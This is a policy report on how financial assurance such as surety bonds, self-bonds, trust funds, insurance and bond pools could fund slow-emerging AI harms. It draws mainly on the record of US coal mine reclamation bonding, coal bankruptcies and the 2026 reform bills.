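# Financial assurance for slow-emerging AI harms: the evidence from mine bonds, asbestos trusts and environmental rules

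## What financial assurance is, and why delay defeats ordinary liability

Financial assurance is a company's proof, required in advance, that money will be available to meet its future obligations or liabilities. Governments usually require it from businesses that can leave damage behind. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, found such requirements in the United States for landfills, oil tankers, hazardous waste plants, offshore rigs, underground fuel tanks, wells, nuclear power stations and mines. The proof may be an insurance policy, a third party's promise to pay, or cash in a fund that the company cannot draw on.

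Under ordinary liability, by contrast, somebody suffers harm, sues, and then collects from whoever caused it. This works only if the defendant can still pay when the court rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make that condition much harder to meet. If a system released today causes harm that people recognise only in fifteen years, the company that released it may no longer have the money.

Nobody has fifteen years' experience of paying for harm from chatbots or AI-written code, so the evidence has to come from older industries: mining, waste, oil, asbestos, coal and nuclear power. Some of these industries set money aside before the harm occurred. In others, courts and legislatures collected it after companies had failed. Even if a scheme created after such failures pays victims well, it does not show that anyone can fund harm in advance.

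### Four kinds of slow AI harm

Latency is the time between the act that causes a harm and the harm's appearance or discovery. At least four kinds of AI harm could have long latencies, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

AI models now write a great deal of code, and some of it contains security flaws. Security flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Shellshock, a bug in Bash, a program on most Unix and Linux computers, dated from 1989 but was discovered only in 2014. There is good evidence for both points, but a large loss from attackers exploiting an AI-written flaw fifteen years later is still conjecture, because the code is too new.

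Psychological harm to young users is partly documented. American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and other injuries among teenagers who had grown attached to AI companions. They allege harm that emerged fairly quickly. No one yet knows how years of such companionship in childhood affect a person by the age of thirty. A twelve-year-old user who seems well today might be a future claimant, meaning a person already exposed to a cause of harm who has no symptoms or claim yet.

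Biased decisions that come to light late are the best-documented slow-emerging AI harm, though most of the evidence comes from simpler systems than today's. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model for childcare benefits that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The wider scandal over false accusations of fraud brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. In that case the state paid, but the payer could as easily be the company that developed the model or a deployer, a company that uses an AI model in a product or service, and either can go bankrupt.

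A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. People have already used open image models to make sexual images of children. Someone could also use an old open model in an attack many years from now, but that is conjecture, and so is who would be liable.

Calhoun and Hiller, who studied the bankruptcy of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, called harms with obscure causes "insidious injuries." The cause is obscure because the disease appears late, affects only some of the people exposed, or has other possible causes, or because the victims live far apart. Much of this description also fits a rejected loan applicant or a depressed former chatbot user.

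### The judgment-proof problem

Liability can fail even when the harm is immediate. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award, and the prospect of those damages deters it less. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most he can lose.

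The same point in symbols: let x be the cost of a company's precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society does best at the x that minimises

x + p(x) × H

A company that must pay for any accident it causes, and that cares only about its expected costs, minimises

x + p(x) × A

If a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, it takes only as much care as it would if the harm equaled its assets. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

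The problem is milder where the company pays only if it was negligent. Taking reasonable care then removes the liability altogether, so a company with assets somewhat below H may still find reasonable care worth the cost.

Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. If the man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims, so he may sensibly decline. That is the economic case for making cover compulsory. But in Shavell's model, insured companies take the right amount of care only if insurers can see how careful each one is and charge accordingly; if insurers cannot, a fully insured company takes no care. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concludes that insurers could make them safer,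 though probably only under a carefully designed mandate.

Requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets has a different drawback, because it can shut out firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage, while its expected damage, after allowing for the low odds of an accident, is only $100,000. An owner who could easily pay the $100,000 may not have the millions. Shavell (2005) returned to this point in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

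Some economists have doubted that judgment-proof companies are careless. T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that they might even take too much care, since an accident would have taken the money they spend on safety anyway. van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that shareholders would take spare cash out of such a company as dividends, so each dollar spent on safety would cost them a full dollar. That restores Shavell's result, at least for companies without debt. It also implies that the money leaves the company year by year, well before late victims sue, so less is left to compensate them.

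### What delay adds

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of failing in any given year, so its chance of surviving twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Suppose too that its owners discount future money at 8% a year, so a dollar due in twenty years counts for about 21.5 cents now. A $100 million harm that is certain to fall due in year twenty then counts for about $7.7 million in the company's decisions today, or $3.1 million if the company will have only $40 million to lose. In general, a harm of H that falls due in T years counts for the smaller of A and H, times (0.95 ÷ 1.08)ᵀ, where A is the amount the company will have to lose.

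| Years until the harm falls due | Chance the company still exists | Weight today of a $100 million harm | Weight today if assets are $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 million | $40 million |
| 5 | 77% | $52.7 million | $21.1 million |
| 10 | 60% | $27.7 million | $11.1 million |
| 15 | 46% | $14.6 million | $5.8 million |
| 20 | 36% | $7.7 million | $3.1 million |
| 30 | 21% | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |

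Some of this shrinkage is reasonable, because a fund that actually earned 8% a year would need only $21.5 million today to reach $100 million in twenty years. The fall from $21.5 million to $7.7 million comes from the chance that the company will be gone, and the further fall to $3.1 million comes from its limited assets. A $5 million precaution that prevented the whole harm would be well worth it for society, but the company with $40 million would turn it down. A cautious trustee who could count on a return of only 3% would want about $55 million now to guarantee the same payment, which suggests how unwelcome a demand for full advance funding would be.

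The 5% is an assumption, and a young company may well face worse odds. A company's liabilities also don't always end when the company does. Boyd notes that a buyer of a whole business normally takes on its debts to victims as well. But if the owners sell the assets piecemeal, or retire them one by one, the victims may have nobody to sue.

Owners can also choose when to close a company. In *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, Mason and Swanson (1996) model shareholders who decide how much to invest, spend on care and pay themselves, knowing that a large bill may arrive later. In some conditions, their best course is to strip the company of its assets and close it before the bill arrives, which the two economists call looting. Limited liability makes this possible because shareholders can never lose more than the company owns, and only people who have already been harmed can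 bring a claim, so future victims cannot reach today's assets. The legal scholar Mark Roe thought that deliberate early liquidation would be uncommon, given how managers run modern corporations. He may be right, but a company that fails for ordinary commercial reasons leaves people harmed later just as badly off.

### Did hazardous work move into small firms?

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this kind of evasion in American data. They argued that a company facing large damages has a reason to avoid paying, and that a long delay gives it many opportunities to do so. One is to hand the dangerous stage of production to a small, separate firm with few assets to lose.

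Ringleb and Wiggins tested this by comparing 1967, when courts did not yet routinely apply strict liability, with 1980, when they did. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove carelessness. Their regression showed that the entry of small firms between those years was greater in more hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by roughly 20%. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that firms whose workers handled hazardous materials were more likely to split up their production, though this support is not quite independent because Ringleb worked on both papers.

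Twenty percent is a surprisingly large figure for a motive that matters only in some industries. The regression also counts new firms, so the idea that large firms moved dangerous work to small ones is an inference from the pattern. The claim in the summary of a 2002 reprint is only that divestiture "may be a significant problem".

Lott and Manning (2000), in *Have Changing Liability Rules Compensated Workers Twice for Occupational Hazards?*, disputed the legal premise of the divestiture argument. They pointed out that a firm that has exposed workers to a hazard remains liable after it sells or shuts the operation. They also found that workers exposed to carcinogens had been earning higher wages for the risk, and that this premium fell sharply when the new liability took effect. Their legal point is strong for a large firm that sells an old plant and stays in business, but much weaker for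 a firm that was small from the start and no longer exists when the cancers appear. The wage argument does not apply to people outside the firm, because nobody paid them to accept the risk.

The best contrary case comes from oil shipping. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, Congress and many coastal states greatly increased liability for spills. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies then shipped more of the oil themselves, although observers had expected them to leave shipping to small operators with old ships. The majors' share of crude oil moving by water within the United States rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed high. In Britain, where the law had not changed, their shipments rose by only 12% and fell back the next year.

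Brooks explains why with a numerical example. An activity carries a 2% chance of a 1,000-unit accident if done cheaply and 1% if done carefully. A firm that does the work itself takes care and expects a profit of 79. If it hires a supplier worth only 500, the supplier cuts corners and victims bear half the damage from any accident. The two companies together expect 86, so the firm hires the supplier. But if the chance that a court will make the firm pay whatever the supplier cannot exceeds 70%, hiring the supplier is less profitable than doing the work in-house. If the possible damage doubles, the threshold drops to about 57%. Heavier liability therefore encourages large companies to outsource dangerous work, unless courts can hold them liable for what their suppliers cannot pay, in which case it encourages them to keep the work in-house.

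The tanker evidence is somewhat mixed. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that companies owning a single ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, although most of those years came before the new law. The majors' share of American tanker capacity also rose far more slowly than their share of cargo. More importantly, we can learn little from Brooks's result about harm that takes twenty years to appear, because an oil spill is visible the same day, when the large company is still there to sue and everyone knows whose oil it was.

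Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, avoid some of these difficulties by looking at pollution itself. They studied what happened after a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Pollution rose at the subsidiaries' plants, including emissions of chemicals that cause cancer and other chronic disease. Plants without a parent company showed no such change. The size of the Ringleb and Wiggins estimate is doubtful, but companies do seem to respond to how much of their money claimants can collect.

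### How each instrument works

Financial assurance is meant to secure money for claims before the company has any reason to move it out of reach. The main instruments do this in very different ways, and one barely does it.

| Instrument | Who holds the money | What releases it | If the company fails | If the guarantor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The surety, among its general assets | The company defaults and the regulator calls the bond | The surety pays or does the work, up to a fixed sum | The regulator must demand a new bond, perhaps from a company that can no longer get one |
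| Self-bond | The company | The company pays from its own funds | The regulator joins the other creditors | The company is the guarantor, so both fail at once |
| Escrow or trust fund | A bank or trustee | The stated purpose arises, and the trustee pays | The money should stay beyond other creditors' reach | Trust money is separate from the trustee's own, so bad investments are the larger danger |
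| Occurrence policy | The insurer | A claim for harm done during the policy period, even decades later | The policy still answers | Victims depend on the insurer's liquidation or on a state guarantee fund |
| Claims-made policy | The insurer | A claim made during the policy period | Cover lapses unless someone buys an extension | As for an occurrence policy |
| Bond pool | A common fund, usually under state control | A member's own bond falls short | Fees from other members fill the gap | The fund runs dry, and the public pays or the work waits |

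A surety bond works more like a guaranteed loan than like insurance. The surety charges a fee, expects to lose nothing, and can usually recover from the company whatever it has to pay out. It therefore studies the company's finances closely and may ask for collateral when they weaken. This scrutiny is useful to a regulator, but it also makes bonds scarce and expensive for the companies most likely to need them. A bank's letter of credit serves much the same purpose.

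A self-bond is the company's own promise to pay, backed only by its finances; some laws call it self-insurance or a financial test. It costs almost nothing, but it fails when the company cannot pay, which is when it is needed. According to Boyd, environmental claims generally get no special priority over other debts in an American bankruptcy. A captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, can be little different from a self-bond if it is backed only by the firm's own money. Trout would bar pure captives from any AI insurance mandate.

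For slow harm, the choice between an occurrence policy and a claims-made policy matters more than any other term of the insurance contract. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot in 2027, it harms a child that year, and she sues in 2042. Under an occurrence policy, the company's 2027 insurer must cover the claim, even if the company closed in 2033. But the policy limit will be in 2027 money, someone has to find the old policy, and the lawyers may argue over which year a gradual injury belongs to. Under a claims-made policy, only a 2042 insurer could cover the claim, and a company that closed in 2033 would not have one. The company could have bought an extended reporting period when it closed, but that is when a failing company has the least money to pay for it.

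Insurers prefer claims-made terms for risks they cannot foresee, and they can also stop offering cover altogether. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, a Cato Institute article, describes how the American market for pollution cover collapsed after London reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, withdrew in 1984. By the summer of 1986 only one insurer offered cover for gradual pollution, and Congress twice had to postpone rules requiring companies to carry it.

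### Known duties and uncertain liabilities

A mining company that digs a pit knows it will have to fill it in. The cost is uncertain and the date may slip, but the duty exists from the first day. An engineer can estimate the cost, a regulator can revise the estimate as the pit grows, and a surety mainly has to judge whether the company will do the work.

An asbestos manufacturer's liability in 1950 was quite different. Nobody could tell how many people would fall ill, which people, when, or what a court would award. It is hard to set a fixed sum for such a liability, and the sum is nearly always wrong. Boyd similarly distinguishes assurance that works as a bond from assurance that works as insurance.

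Accounting rules widen the gap. A company records an uncertain liability only when the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. When a company places a risky business in a new, separate firm, a liability that nobody can reasonably estimate enters the new firm's accounts at zero, according to *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). The new firm can look solvent because its accounts leave out its largest risk.

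All four slow AI harms are mainly uncertain liabilities. Lawmakers could turn small parts of them into known duties, such as repairing software for ten years or preserving the records of automated decisions. A bond could secure these duties, but it wouldn't help anyone estimate how much to set aside for injuries that may never happen. A success with mines is therefore weaker evidence that financial assurance would work for AI than a success with occupational disease.

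### Four questions for every case

The older industries differ in too many ways for a single measure of success. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Was the sum right? An estimate made at the start can be far too low, and a company that makes its own estimate has every reason to keep it low.
2. Was the money really there? A trust fund holds assets, whereas a self-bond may hold only the company's good opinion of itself.
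3. Did it last long enough? Policies lapse, insurers withdraw, and funds pay early claimants generously and later ones little.
4. Could victims reach it? They may be unable to prove what harmed them. They may also be too late. A limitation period sets the time within which a victim must sue after learning of the harm, and a long-stop sets a final date after which no suit is possible. If the long-stop is ten years and the illness takes fifteen, a full fund is of no use to them.

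## Mine reclamation bonds in the United States

Coal mining is the longest-running American test of requiring companies to guarantee the cost of damage before they cause it. It is also one of the easiest cases, because a mining company knows from the start that it will have to repair the land. When mine bonds have fallen short, it has usually been for more ordinary reasons than unforeseeable harm. A bonding scheme for AI would face those same problems, along with others specific to AI.

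Before 1977, coal companies could often abandon mines without repairing the land. By 2017, governments had spent about $3.9 billion repairing those old mines, partly from a fee on new coal. At least $10.2 billion of work remained, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 (SMCRA) was meant to stop these costs from growing.

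### What the 1977 law requires

To get a permit to mine coal, a company must submit a plan for restoring the land, which the law calls reclamation. It generally has to restore the land's approximate original shape, replant it, show that the plants have survived for five years (ten in dry regions) and meet water standards. Before the permit takes effect, the company must also provide financial assurance large enough for the regulator to finish the work if the company does not. The regulator sets the amount and can change it as the mine grows or costs rise. Most coal states run their own programmes, and the federal Office of Surface Mining supervises them.

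In 2017 regulators held about $10.2 billion in financial assurance, coincidentally the same amount as the cleanup cost for the old mines. This included $7.8 billion in surety bonds, $1.2 billion in collateral such as cash and letters of credit, and another $1.2 billion in self-bonds. Four-fifths of the collateral was in Texas.

Companies forfeited more than 450 of these assurances between July 2007 and June 2016, meaning that they failed to restore the land and the regulator collected the money. Regulators told GAO that the money covered the work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. They did not yet know about the other 26%. Among the cases with known outcomes, the money was enough about 70% of the time, a respectable record that accounts focused on the disasters tend to omit.

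The record has some limitations. It counts bonds rather than dollars, so a huge shortfall counts the same as a trivial one. The undecided cases may be the difficult ones, since badly damaged sites take longer to assess. The record also leaves out state bond pools, where individual bonds are small by design. Most of the forfeitures came from Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have many small mines.

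When a bond fell short, the company had often departed from its mining plan or caused water pollution whose cost nobody had estimated at the start. Some regulators also miscalculated the bonds. In 2010 the Office of Surface Mining sampled permits in 23 states, and in ten of those states it could not confirm that every bond it checked was adequate. Kentucky had left out the cost of moving machinery to the site, and Pennsylvania had not used the actual size of the excavations. Both states later raised their requirements, Kentucky only after the federal office began proceedings to take over that part of its programme.

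Regulators can correct a low estimate of restoration costs, but only while the company still has income and a reason to keep its permit. When Utah recalculated the cost of restoring one mine in 2014, it asked the operator for about $195,000 on top of the $445,000 the state already held. The operator had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never paid. By contrast, the operator of a working mine on Navajo land supplied an extra $5.7 million when the federal office asked.

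### What happened to the self-bonds

The coal law lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. To qualify, a company must, among other conditions, have a credit rating of at least A, a net worth of at least $10 million, or fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

Under this limit, a company with a $400 million self-bond should be worth at least $1.6 billion, but the accounts it submits describe its past finances. A subsidiary that applies for a self-bond need not disclose its parent's finances, even though a struggling parent may draw on the subsidiary's assets. State regulators also did not always know how much the same company had self-bonded elsewhere. When the Office of Surface Mining wrote the rules in 1983, it wanted regulators to be able to apply them without hiring financial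 experts. By 2018 its officials thought the large coal companies had become too complicated for regulators to do so.

Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. Together they had about $2 billion in self-bonds, which are companies' own promises to pay for mine cleanup. Peabody alone had more than $1 billion (Associated Press, 2016). Joe Pizarchik, then head of the Office of Surface Mining, said, "There is no money behind that promise" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program*, 2016).

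Wyoming had already seen how hard it was to replace a self-bond. In 2015 officials there found that one company had stopped meeting the conditions for self-bonds, and they ordered it to provide other assurance in place of its $411 million promise. The operator went bankrupt before doing so. Federal rules required it either to find other assurance or to stop mining and restore the land. Wyoming let it keep mining without valid assurance, because the state judged that restoration was more likely if the mine kept earning money. In return, the state got a $61 million claim, about 15% of the promised sum, that would be paid ahead of other creditors if the company went into liquidation. The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the state's order.

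The outcome was much better than many people feared. After their bankruptcies, all three companies replaced self-bonds worth about $2.4 billion in total, according to *Coal Bankruptcy* by the Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC). WORC is a network of community groups that took part in the court cases, so it had reason to present the result as a victory. Its total is somewhat higher than GAO's, but it is not in doubt that the companies replaced the bonds. By March 2017, every top company in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the country's most productive coalfield, had given up self-bonds or promised to, according to the Sightline Institute (2017), a think tank that had campaigned against them. Nationally, the Sierra Club (2016), an environmental group, counted $3.86 billion in self-bonds in mid-2016, and GAO reported $1.2 billion a year later.

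Luck played a part. WORC reported that surety companies had bid less than expected for Peabody's business, and it could not tell whether they had seen a good opportunity or were too confident about coal. If the coal companies had gone into liquidation in 2016, the states would have joined other creditors in claiming whatever was left.

West Virginia did less well. State and federal regulators had let Alpha self-bond more than $240 million of reclamation work there. According to the Sierra Club, Alpha would have defaulted on all of it if it could not reorganise, so regulators had little choice but to accept a risky plan. Sightline reported that one company had left bankruptcy without enough money to replace its self-bonds in West Virginia and was still mining. In 2017 the state still held $140 million of self-bonds.

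### The case for self-bonding

The industry argues that a financially strong company's promise is good enough, so it shouldn't have to pay a surety for protection nobody needs. Federal regulators accepted a version of this argument in 1983, when they noted that some companies were so sound that bankruptcy was improbable. At an assumed fee of 1% a year, $2 billion of surety bonds would cost $20 million annually, which a company could instead spend on wages or on restoring land. Defenders can also point out that taxpayers did not end up restoring Wyoming's biggest mines after the three major bankruptcies.

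The case for self-bonding is weakened by the fact that a surety should be willing to cover a sound company at a low price. If sureties charge a high price or refuse cover, the regulator learns of a risk that last year's accounts may not show. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees much federal land, followed this reasoning when it ended self-bonds for metal mines in 2001. It noted that companies strong enough to self-bond should have little trouble finding other assurance, and that self-bonds are less secure where commodity prices swing.

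Changes in coal prices affect every producer at once, so companies that qualified for self-bonding in good years were likely to get into trouble together. Cloud Peak Energy, a large Wyoming producer that had so far avoided bankruptcy, voluntarily gave up self-bonding in early 2017 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. If regulators had kept accepting its self-bonds because of its reputation for stability, they would have been left with another bankrupt company's promise to pay for reclamation.

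A stronger argument is that ending self-bonds abruptly can do harm. A company that suddenly has to find hundreds of millions of dollars of assurance in a slump may collapse, leaving nobody to restore the land. The Wyoming case supports this. But it is a reason to phase self-bonds out gradually, or never to accept them in the first place, and only a weak reason to keep them. According to Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, bankrupt companies also used this risk to their advantage, because they could argue that they might have to liquidate unless regulators let them continue self-bonding.

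An AI developer with a high valuation and little history would make a similar request. Its valuation might be many times the $10 million net worth that a coal company needed, but it could fall just as investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

### Moving the duty to a weaker company

The replacements for the self-bonds covered only the obligations that the big companies still had. Macey and Salovaara (2019), in *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, used securities filings and reorganisation plans to trace what had happened to the rest of the obligations. They found that between 2012 and 2017, four of the largest American coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion in environmental and retiree liabilities through bankruptcy, or 22% of all the debt that the companies discharged.

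Peabody and Arch began moving their obligations to another company years before the courts became involved. In 2007 Peabody spun off Patriot Coal, which received 13% of Peabody's coal reserves but 40% of its healthcare obligations, along with $233 million in clean-up costs. A year later Arch transferred 12% of its assets and 97% of its retiree and healthcare liabilities to Patriot. Patriot then owed more than $2 billion that Peabody and Arch had incurred. It went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015, and the obligations disappeared with the company.

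Peabody did something similar in its own 2016 bankruptcy, when it placed hundreds of millions of dollars in environmental obligations in a subsidiary called Gold Fields. Gold Fields then became a trust whose only purpose was to wind itself up. It had about $6 million in assets against almost $13 billion in claims, at least $745 million of them environmental.

Ringleb and Wiggins had to infer from counts of new firms that companies moved their risks into small ones. Here, documents record the transfers, with names and dates. The $5.2 billion shows how much a group of companies could shed when regulators and retirees held promises instead of money. It doesn't measure how far reclamation bonds fell short, because it combines environmental obligations with promises to retired miners, and the bonds never covered the latter.

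Macey and Salovaara argue that paying environmental claims first in a bankruptcy achieves nothing if the company has already moved its good assets elsewhere. They would also let courts reverse older transfers, require honest valuations, and check that a new company can afford the duties it takes on. They concede that none of these remedies is enough by itself. They also conclude that many of the companies' strategies were illegal, which suggests that a law against such transfers is of limited use if nobody enforces it in time.

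In practice, a coal company that reorganises in bankruptcy cannot easily shed a court order to do something, such as treat polluted water. But a duty to pay money usually ranks with the company's ordinary debts. This difference matters a good deal for victims of AI, because damages for a person injured by a chatbot would be a duty to pay money.

### West Virginia's pool

The coal law allows bond pools as an alternative to bonding each mine for its full reclamation cost. Each member posts a small bond and pays the pool a fee on each ton of coal. Six states had such systems in 2017. In West Virginia's, the most closely studied, mining companies post bonds of between $1,000 and $5,000 an acre.

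In late 2023, ProPublica and Mountain State Spotlight reported that West Virginia's fund for restoring mined land was down to $15 million, its lowest level in more than twenty years. The state's environmental agency said it had about $1 billion for reclamation, including companies' bonds. *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System*, a note from West Virginia University, compared a similar total, $1.1 billion, with estimates of $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion for restoring every actively bonded mine in the state.

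It is less clear how much the individual bonds cover. The state legislature's auditors said in 2021 that bonds would cover less than 10% of clean-up costs, whereas the comparison above suggests about a third to a half. The lower figure seems to be based on mines that companies had already abandoned, which are probably the worst cases.

Even a small shortfall in one company's bonds could exceed the money in the fund. Lexington Coal Company holds nearly 200 West Virginia permits, many of them from bankrupt firms. In 2017 Alpha paid it hundreds of millions of dollars to take over permits with heavy clean-up duties. By 2023 Lexington had 135 employees in the state and $167 million in bonds, and a federal judge had held it in contempt over polluted water. If those bonds covered 90% of the cost of restoring its mines, which is a very generous assumption, the remaining 10% would be about $18.6 million,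 more than the fund contained.

Officials had forty years of warnings:

- **1982:** A preliminary study, two years after the state proposed the pool, found that costs would exceed bonds. State officials expected the coal tax to fill the gap, and the federal government approved the pool the next year as "basically sound".
- **Mid-1980s:** Congressional auditors reported that the fund was millions of dollars short and had not allowed for the rising cost of treating polluted streams.
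- **1989–2001:** The Bush and Clinton administrations both told the state that it needed more money.
- **2001:** A federal judge, Charles Haden, condemned "a climate of lawlessness" but left the remedy to the Office of Surface Mining. The state raised its tax slightly. The federal office drafted a rule on long-term water treatment and later dropped it.
- **2020:** The state's top environmental official told a court that the failure of one company, ERP Environmental Fund, would overwhelm the pool.
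- **2021:** Legislative auditors recommended larger bonds and quicker clean-ups. Lawmakers asked Congress for $8 billion instead.

A draft actuarial study in 2023 was more optimistic. It cut the fund's projected liabilities by $115 million, from the $565 million projected in 2022, and forecast that the fund would stay solvent until 2043. The actuary attributed the improvement to better estimates of the cost of building water treatment plants. He also acknowledged that the state had not given him the data to fully address concerns about the many permits that produce no coal and the small number of mines whose taxes support the fund.

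The fund's income depends on coal production, so when mines close, its income falls and its costs rise. A fund for AI harms that charged a fee on current sales would have the same design flaw unless it built up a reserve while sales were high.

Money also doesn't guarantee that restoration will start promptly. West Virginia's auditors found that the median wait between a bond's forfeiture and the start of restoration was 67 months.

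Virginia's pool is in a similar position. It held $13.2 million in 2024, and nine companies each had clean-up liabilities larger than that, according to the Virginia Conservation Network, which campaigns for larger bonds and cites a state-commissioned study. One of the nine, A&G Coal, had liabilities of more than $190 million. Virginia banned self-bonds in 2014 but still accepts A&G's earlier ones, even though a senior A&G official said in 2025 that the company was $41 million in debt.

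### Sureties and the same declining industry

A surety bond avoids the main defect of a self-bond, but only if the surety outlasts the mine. Some sureties have already failed, leaving small bonds partly or wholly uncollected. In Alabama, a surety that had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected $127,000, about 17%. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another failed surety.

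These sums are minor, and GAO has rated the financial risk of surety bonds as low to moderate. Concentration among insurers is the larger danger. Indemnity National Insurance Company holds 66.9% of all surety bonds in West Virginia, according to West Virginia University. If a slump bankrupted several coal companies at once, the state would make most of its claims against this one insurer. The insurer would then try to recover its losses from the same bankrupt companies, or from collateral, which might be coal assets that had lost value in the slump.

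Ordinary insurance works because most policyholders do not have losses at the same time. Coal companies tend to fail together, so having dozens of coal clients spreads a surety's risk less than it would if they failed independently. This makes the Peabody rescue look more fragile. Replacing self-bonds was a clear improvement because it moved the risk from the states to the surety industry, but the states still depend on the industry being able to pay.

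### Regulators who cannot afford to use the bond

Regulators can also threaten to call in a bond, but they are reluctant to do it. Since a surety can recover its money from the mining company, calling in the bond on one mine may push the company into insolvency and leave the regulator responsible for all its other mines. Demanding a bigger bond can have the same effect. Officials told GAO that they may struggle to get more money from a financially weak operator without driving it out of business.

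This problem gets worse as the bond gets smaller. A regulator that holds the full cost of restoration can let a company fail and hire someone else to do the work, but if it holds only a tenth of the cost, it has good reason to keep the company in business, whatever the company does. WyoFile, a Wyoming news outlet, described the state's bonds as money the state would call on only if a company went into liquidation.

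In 2021 a West Virginia inspector cited Lexington for leaving a dangerous cliff at its Twilight mine and ordered the company to fix it by the next day. Over the following two years the state extended that deadline 25 times, accepting the company's explanation that bad weather had delayed the work.

Companies can also postpone reclamation costs by leaving a mine idle without closing it. GAO's November 2026 audit, *Coal Mine Reclamation*, which has the same title as an earlier report, counted over 5,000 coal permits and found that more than half had produced no coal since 2000. About 35% of all permits were for sites being restored. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reported that hundreds of the idle mines are in Appalachia, where operators have not fully restored thousands of acres.

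Delay in restoring a mine raises the odds that the company will go bankrupt before it finishes, according to GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety*. The Office of Surface Mining does not record how long restoration takes at idle mines. It lost 35% of its staff between 2024 and May 2026 and has not published its required annual report since 2020.

### How large is the gap?

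The most widely used regional estimate comes from *Repairing the Damage* (2021), by Appalachian Voices, an environmental group that campaigns for stricter bonding. The report used state and federal records to identify land still in need of work in seven eastern coal states, and found 207,000 acres with no significant restoration and 426,000 acres with some. It applied average costs per acre for surface mines, the surface parts of underground mines, and processing plants, then added the cost of long-term water treatment. It estimated that the work would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, or roughly $12,000 to $15,500 an acre. Available bonds totaled $3.8 billion, or about $6,000 an acre.

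The difference of $3.7 billion to $6 billion does not predict what taxpayers will pay, because solvent companies will restore much of the land themselves. However, a regulator generally cannot use a spare bond from one mine to restore another, so the bonds are less useful than their total suggests. Average costs are also far too low for the few sites where steep cliffs or polluted water complicate the work. The estimate is good enough to show that regulators could not restore all of this land with the bonds they hold, but it cannot show which mines companies will abandon.

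Five years later, there is still no official figure to compare with it. Coal companies have had to post bonds for nearly half a century, but nobody in government can say how much of the reclamation the bonds would cover. In 2026, GAO auditors found that the liabilities at long-idle mines were unclear because the federal regulator does not systematically track them, as Ward reported.

### The 2026 bills

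Two bills in the House of Representatives address most of these failures. The *Bond Improvement and Reclamation Assurance Act of 2026*, introduced in January, deals mainly with the size of bonds. Regulators would have to assume that a mine would close five years after getting its permit, unless the company proved otherwise. They would also have to allow for inflation and the extra cost of an early closure. Each time a permit changed hands, they would have to recalculate the bond and make the buyer post the full amount.

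The same bill would make it harder to escape reclamation duties by leaving them with a financially weak company. After a permit was transferred or revised, the permit holder would remain liable for all the regulator's restoration costs. So would anyone who owned at least 30% of the permit holder, and anyone who owned at least 30% of that owner. Rules like these might have kept Alpha responsible for the mines it paid Lexington to take, although a parent company that later gave up its shares could be harder to hold liable.

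The U.S. House of Representatives' *Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from May, focuses on who guarantees the cleanup money. It would end self-bonding and bar companies from offering coal, coal mines or coal-processing plants as collateral. The Interior Department would have to limit any one surety's share of a state's coal bonds and set minimum levels of cash and collateral for sureties. To get approval for a bond pool, a state would have to report seven years of forfeitures and costs and provide a five-year forecast showing that the pool would be financially sound.

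Five years is a short horizon for a fund that may have to pay for decades, so West Virginia's pool might well pass the test. The other provisions match the record closely, but their prospects of becoming law look poor. All the sponsors are Democrats, the House referred both bills to its Natural Resources Committee, and E&E News' *Dems float package to curb coal mine pollution* reported resistance from the mining industry. In 2018, GAO asked Congress to end self-bonding, and a similar bill in 2024 got no further than committee. GAO noted that, as of February 2026, Congress had not passed a law ending the practice.

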